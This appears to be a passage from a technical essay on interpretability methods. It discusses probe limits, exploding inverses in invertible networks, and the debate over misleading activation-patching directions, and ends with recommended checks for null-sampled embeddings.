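A new probe can also fail if it is too weak or receives the embedding in a form it can't easily use. Balunović and colleagues attacked three published methods on the Adult census data, first with the kind of adversary used in training, then with a larger network or simple preprocessing. The first attack on MaxEnt-ARL was 50.00% accurate, and an analyst who stopped there would have reported perfect removal, but the second was 85.18% accurate. For the other two methods, accuracy rose from 72.05% to 84.58% and from 66.68% to 74.50%.

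Their own method gives an upper limit on the accuracy of any possible probe. It uses a separate invertible encoder for each group, so they can calculate how likely any embedding is under each group's distribution. The best possible adversary always chooses the more likely group. If the groups are equally common, its accuracy is (1 + Δ) / 2, where Δ is the statistical distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. On the census data, the limit was 61.12%, and the attack they trained reached 59.56%. The limit is only as reliable as the estimated distribution of the inputs, and encoding a person's data requires knowing their group. For an ordinary encoder, a failed probe shows only that this particular probe found nothing.

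### When the inverse breaks down

An invertible network has an exact inverse in theory, but computers round numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a coupling layer that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. The inverse multiplies by 10, so any rounding error grows tenfold with each layer. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers of this size with an error of up to about 7 × 10⁻⁹. After eight layers of the inverse, that error can grow to about 0.7 in a number whose original value was 1.

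This happens in real networks. Behrmann and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested whether it could encode and then recover images. The reconstruction error was infinite for every image of three kinds of random noise, and for 25% to 39% of the images in three sets of unfamiliar photographs. The model successfully recovered CIFAR-10 images and pictures of house numbers.

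Their results on celebrity portraits, the same kind of data that Kehrenberg and colleagues used, are more directly relevant to null-sampling. When they drew embeddings at random instead of computing them from photographs, several of the decoded portraits contained pixels with no valid value. A null-sample is also decoded from an embedding that no photograph produced, so a network may reconstruct every photograph perfectly and still fail on the null-samples.

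Kehrenberg and colleagues keep each layer's scale between 0.5 and 1.5, which should reduce the risk. Behrmann and colleagues found that a similar restriction, to between 0.5 and 1, made their own network more stable, but they also prove that there is no overall limit on how much the inverse of such layers can magnify an error. The portrait network has 96 coupling layers, so an error that doubled in every layer would grow by a factor of about 8 × 10²⁸. During training, the likelihood term heavily penalises small scales, which makes this growth unlikely for ordinary inputs but not for inputs far from the training data.

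Moderate numerical errors are more dangerous than broken pixels, which are easy to notice, because they may look like a smear or a change of shade that the analyst attributes to the zeroed region. Re-encoding the null-sample should return the edited embedding almost exactly, so a clear mismatch indicates a numerical problem. The analyst has to re-encode the raw output, because saving it as an ordinary image file rounds the pixels and cuts off values outside the normal range. The analyst can also repeat the decoding in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller, and if the picture changes visibly, the first one was unreliable.

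Someone who can choose the network can reduce these errors through its design or training. Layers that only shift their input magnify errors by a bounded amount, and Residual Flow, a different invertible design, had no infinite errors on any of the image sets. Behrmann and colleagues also trained an invertible classifier with a penalty on sensitivity in both directions. The penalty reduced its reconstruction errors from infinite to about 0.001 without lowering its accuracy.

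### The order of the checks

The first check below can show that a null-sample is unusable, so there is little point in running the others before it.

1. **Re-encode the null-sample.** With an invertible network, the result should match the edited embedding almost exactly. With other decoders, it should be as close as is usual for unedited embeddings. If it isn't, the picture is not evidence about the region, and the analyst should try a less unusual replacement value or a better decoder. If it is, the analyst can say that the picture fits the edited embedding, but not that every detail comes from it.

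2. **Decode repeatedly, and decode other embeddings.** The analyst can attribute a detail to the embedding only if it stays fixed across samples and changes when the embedding changes.

3. **Zero random regions that match the chosen one.** Only if they change the attribute much less can the analyst say that the decoder's output for it depends particularly on the chosen region.

4. **Train new probes on the zeroed region, the kept region and both together.** They should include strong non-linear probes, tested on new inputs. If only the zeroed region predicts the attribute, the analyst can say that the region holds it and that these probes found no trace elsewhere. If both regions predict it, the edit did not remove the attribute, however neutral the picture looks. If only the combination does, neither region holds it alone. If no probe succeeds, the attribute in the pictures may come from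 the decoder.

5. **Train a new decoder on the kept region alone.** If the attribute returns, the first null-sample exaggerated the loss, and the kept region contains a copy or something closely correlated with it. If it stays away, the analyst can say that two decoders, one of them trained for the purpose, could not draw it from that region.

6. **Repeat the procedure with an untrained encoder.** This is necessary only for claims about what the encoder has learned. If the attribute shows up equally well, the analyst can still say that the trained embedding contains it, but cannot credit the training. If it shows up only with the trained encoder, training probably made the attribute easier to decode.

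## From what an embedding contains to what a model uses

The checks so far show what a region contains and what a decoder extracts from it, but not what a model that reads the same embedding uses. Finding out usually takes an experiment, but a researcher who builds a classifier to read only certain coordinates knows from the start which part of the embedding it uses.

### A classifier that ignores most of its embedding

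Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built such a classifier from an invertible network in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). A few of the embedding's coordinates, written z_s, serve as the logits, or class scores. The classifier does not use the remaining coordinates, z_n. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of the validation images. This error rate is similar to those of two ordinary networks, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

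The researchers then combined two images:

1. Encode both images.
2. Keep the logits of one and take the remaining coordinates from the other.
3. Run the network backwards on the combined embedding.

The resulting picture looks like the second image but has exactly the same logits as the first, so the classifier gives it the same probability for each of the 1,000 classes. The coordinates the classifier doesn't use determined so much of the picture that the researchers could combine almost any content with any set of logits. One likely reason is that the logits are only 1,000 numbers in an embedding as large as the image.

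These pictures would be natural images if the two parts were independent:

P(z_s, z_n) = P(z_s) P(z_n).

The results on handwritten digits show that this condition fails. A classifier trained on z_n alone got 0.34% of the test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for the logits. Since both parts predict the digit almost perfectly, they can't be independent, and an ordinary image would hardly ever combine the logits of a 7 with the other coordinates of a 3. The ImageNet pictures still looked close to natural, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. The conclusion about use doesn't depend on the condition, because the unread coordinates encoded the digit and the classifier had no way to use them.

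Replacing z_n transforms the decoded picture without changing the prediction, which is determined by the logits. Because the logits contribute little to the picture, an analyst who judged importance from decoded pictures would wrongly conclude that z_n matters more to the prediction than they do. Jacobsen and colleagues swapped values of z_n instead of setting them to zero, but no replacement would change the prediction.

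The problem also occurs in networks that aren't invertible. The researchers adjusted the pixels of one image until an ordinary ResNet produced approximately the same logits for it as for another image. The two images could still have completely different content.

A test with two spheres helps explain why accurate classifiers can ignore so much. The spheres have the same centre, 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. An invertible network reached 100% accuracy, but swapping coordinates revealed a way to move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

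Jacobsen and colleagues also give a simpler classifier with the same weakness. It computes a point's distance from the centre without the last coordinate, and labels the point "outer" if that distance is above 5.5. On the outer sphere, each squared coordinate averages 1, so leaving one out typically reduces the distance from 10 to √99 ≈ 9.95. The classifier fails there only if the last coordinate is larger than about 8.4 in size, which practically never happens by chance, and it was perfectly accurate in their test. Yet changing only the last coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, and the classifier will still label it "inner". Training for accuracy doesn't push a network to use the hundredth coordinate when the other 99 are enough.

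Their remedy mirrors the method of Kehrenberg and colleagues, with an adversary that tries to predict the class from z_n. After this training, swapping z_n between digits changed the style of the writing but not the digit. However, a new classifier trained on z_n was wrong only 27.7% of the time, compared with about 90% for random guessing among ten digits. The unread region therefore still predicted the digit fairly well, although the decoded pictures did not show this.

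### Editing the embedding and watching the output

For most networks, researchers don't know in advance which regions of the embedding the model uses, so they feed the edited embedding back into the model, as in *Amnesic Probing*. A change in the output shows that the model responds to the edit. To conclude that the model normally uses the region, they also have to assume that the edited embedding triggers the same computation as an ordinary one. An unchanged output doesn't rule out that the model uses the region, since it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

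Grant and colleagues examine that assumption. In their example, the natural range is a disc of radius 1, and swapping coordinates between two points in it can produce the point (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and so outside the disc. One swap between two points in a ball of radius 1 can't produce a point farther out than this in any number of dimensions, because each point contributes at most 1 to the squared length. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain the result of every possible swap. The researchers also tried three common editing methods on language models, all of which produced embeddings that differed measurably from ordinary ones.

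An edit that moves an embedding outside its natural range can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the embedding h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing later in the model changes. The swapped coordinates in the invertible classifier are an extreme example, because swapping them cannot affect the classifier's output, even though the swap is the main thing a person sees in the decoded image.

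An edit can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that ordinary inputs never switch on. Their example is small enough to check by hand. An embedding (a, b, c, d) feeds three units:

u_1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u_2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

u_3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The model outputs "A" if the sum of the three is positive and "B" otherwise. To change a "B" to an "A", an experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

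| Embedding | u_1 | u_2 | u_3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), ordinary A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), ordinary A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), ordinary B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), ordinary B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edited (0, 0, 1, 0) gets its answer entirely from u_3, which is zero for every ordinary input. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss this and count two successes.

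Writing zeros can have the same effect in this network. The third number is 1 for every ordinary input, so it contains no information about the class. Setting it to zero in (1, 0, 1, 0) makes u_3 equal to 1 and raises the sum from 0.25 to 1.25. A behavioural test with zeros would therefore suggest that the model depends heavily on an uninformative number. Replacing the number with its mean would leave the sum unchanged, because the mean is also 1.

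An edit can also appear to work in one context and then fail in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, whose score depends partly on a number from elsewhere in the network. For ordinary inputs, the model answers C only when this number exceeds 1.25. After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), the threshold drops to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the number was below 0.75 would not notice the difference. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting how far the edits move embeddings from the natural range.

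Whether a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim. An edit that succeeds through u_3 shows that an edit can make the model answer A, but it is no evidence that the model normally recognises A from this region.

### The dispute over misleading directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that edits along a single direction are especially likely to mislead. Their smallest example turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second number to the third, so the output is x. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

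Now suppose an experimenter edits along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two numbers. For an input of 1, the three numbers are (1, 0, 1). Replacing their component along this direction with the one from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input to the output, although neither of the first two numbers normally does. The model ignores the first number and the second is normally fixed, but the edit uses variation in the first to change the second.

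Null-sampling a direction has the same weakness. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero. Setting only one of the first two numbers to zero would leave the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the same name-completion task that Li and Janson used. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns by gradient descent the direction whose replacement best changes the answer. They searched in an MLP, a block of neurons inside one layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

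The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 numbers, and a matrix reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 of its directions have no effect on later layers. For the residual stream, "ignored" means the three components most responsible for supplying the name take no input from that part. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part, and replacing the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers concluded that the edit had created a route through the MLP that GPT-2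 doesn't normally use. They expect such directions to be common, and found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that these directions will be common but object to calling them illusions. Embeddings vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that carries information can also have an ignored part. They apply the test to the last number in the three-number example, which both sides regard as the true carrier. Without the ignored part of its direction, the edit from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

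This counterexample is not decisive, because the trimmed direction is shorter than length one and restoring its length brings the output back to 5. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that rescaling would make the shortfall larger. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both trimmed directions lie along it. The three-number network therefore can't show whether the test separates true carriers from misleading directions.

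Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Replacing the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can exaggerate effects, since it counts a reduction of about 50% when the model's probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. That is true, but GPT-2's preference is usually much stronger, with odds of about 33 to 1. A reduction of 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6.5 to 1, so the edit had a substantial effect even though it rarely changed the answer.

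Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual questions, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. A direction trained this way may have learned only to produce the other answer. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two directions that both matter but normally cancel out, though they consider this unlikely to be widespread. They also concede that there is no settled definition of the true explanation. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, replacing the entire MLP did not move the answer in the intended direction (last row of the table), so changing the answer through one direction inside it is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally gets the order of the names from there. They recommend checking the mechanism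 as well as the answer, and searching in the residual stream, because everything the earlier layers have computed at that position passes through it.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

Neither side could check its interpretation against a known mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this possible by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway consists of 24 units that stay at zero for every test prompt, so the model's ordinary answers do not change, but an edit that pushes the model into an unusual state can switch them on. Liu and Chen then turned the units off again to test whether an edit had succeeded only because of them.

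They made 1,405,500 edits in all, mostly on two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it chooses between "is" and "are".

Liu and Chen then compared ways of detecting successes that depended on a planted pathway. They scored each detector by its AUROC (also called AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random success of that kind above a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5.

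An obvious way to detect successes through a planted pathway is to measure how far the edited embedding is from ordinary ones. The researchers measured the distance to the nearest ordinary embedding and, in the local-PCA version, to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones. On the gender task, both measures did worse than chance in every model, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46, because successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to ordinary embeddings than genuine successes were. The researchers suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Reversing the score wouldn't give a reliable detector, since on the agreement task the distances were close to chance in the Pythia models, with AUROCs of up to 0.62.

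Their own detector looks at what happens later in the model:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its range of values on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Run the edited model again, holding every neuron within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears.

This test had AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. The result is almost guaranteed for newly added units, because holding a unit at its usual value of zero is nearly the same as turning it off.

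A harder version spreads the pathway over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual. This lowered the AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that compares patterns across neurons reached 0.73 to 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's gender task. Individual figures are also somewhat unstable, as repeating one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor changed some AUROCs by up to 0.21.

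The experiments support the warning about learned directions. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways were visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity later in the model reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, some false successes remained despite the penalty, and nearly all of these still came through the planted pathways.

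Because planted pathways can't show how often the problem arises naturally, Liu and Chen applied the range test to unmodified models. They counted successes in which out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical preference. With standard edits, the share of such successes was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

The share of successes that depended on out-of-range activity rose to about 30% in one Qwen setting, where the researchers barred DAS from the direction it had previously learned and from either the one or the four directions with the most variance. On the agreement task, the counts were 49 of 154 with one high-variance direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded. All of these edits were applied to the final word of the prompt. The researchers call them candidates because there is no known answer to check against in an unmodified model. In Pythia-6.9B,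 the same kind of restricted search with one high-variance direction excluded had 2,232 successes, none of which depended on out-of-range activity. That fits the view of Wu and colleagues that genuine information is often spread over many directions.

The low rates are reassuring only about single neurons. In models with planted pathways, the same count detected 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations of neurons.

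### What carries over to decoded images

Only Jacobsen and colleagues decoded images. The other studies measured predictions, so their results apply only partly to null-samples.

The geometry is the same for a decoder as for a classifier, because whether a swap leaves the natural range depends on the embeddings. A decoder is also a network, so it can have hidden pathways. For example, if the sum u_1 + u_2 + u_3 set the brightness of a pixel, zeroing the uninformative third number would brighten the picture. However, the measured rates of 0.8% and 30% do not indicate how often null-sampling activates unusual parts of an image decoder.

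Which directions have no effect depends on the decoder. An invertible network has none, because every change to the embedding changes the image. The diffusion decoder built by Bordes and colleagues reduces 2,048 numbers to 512 before using them, so it ignores at least 1,536 directions, or three quarters of the total, the same share as in GPT-2's MLP. An analyst who searched for the direction with the largest effect on its pictures could therefore find a misleading mixture of directions the decoder uses and directions it ignores. Removing the ignored part and decoding again would be a sensible check. Kehrenberg and colleagues fixed their region before training rather than searching for it afterwards, so their null-samples are less exposed to this problem.

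The range test could also be adapted to null-samples by holding the decoder's units within their usual ranges during decoding. A large change in the picture would indicate that the decoder had relied on unusual activity. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would probably also miss unusual combinations of activity. Even when an edited embedding lies close to ordinary ones, the decoder may not be working normally.

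The size of a visible change is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In the invertible classifier, completely changing the content did not affect the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues also created the opposite case by adding to each handwritten digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class. Networks trained on these images made no training errors, but on test images without the pixel, an invertible classifier got 57% wrong and a ResNet 74%. A null-sample that removed only this pixel would look almost identical to the reconstruction, even though the pixel had determined many of the predictions.

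To find out what a model uses, an analyst should decode the edited embedding and also pass it directly to the rest of the model. Running the model on the decoded picture instead is equivalent only if the decoder exactly inverts the encoder. Otherwise, the model may respond to details that the decoder added.

In the 2020 method, the final classifier receives only z_u, so it can't use anything in z_b. But a null-sample doesn't show whether the classifier uses the traces of gender that remain in z_u. To find out, an analyst has to remove those traces and see whether the predictions change.
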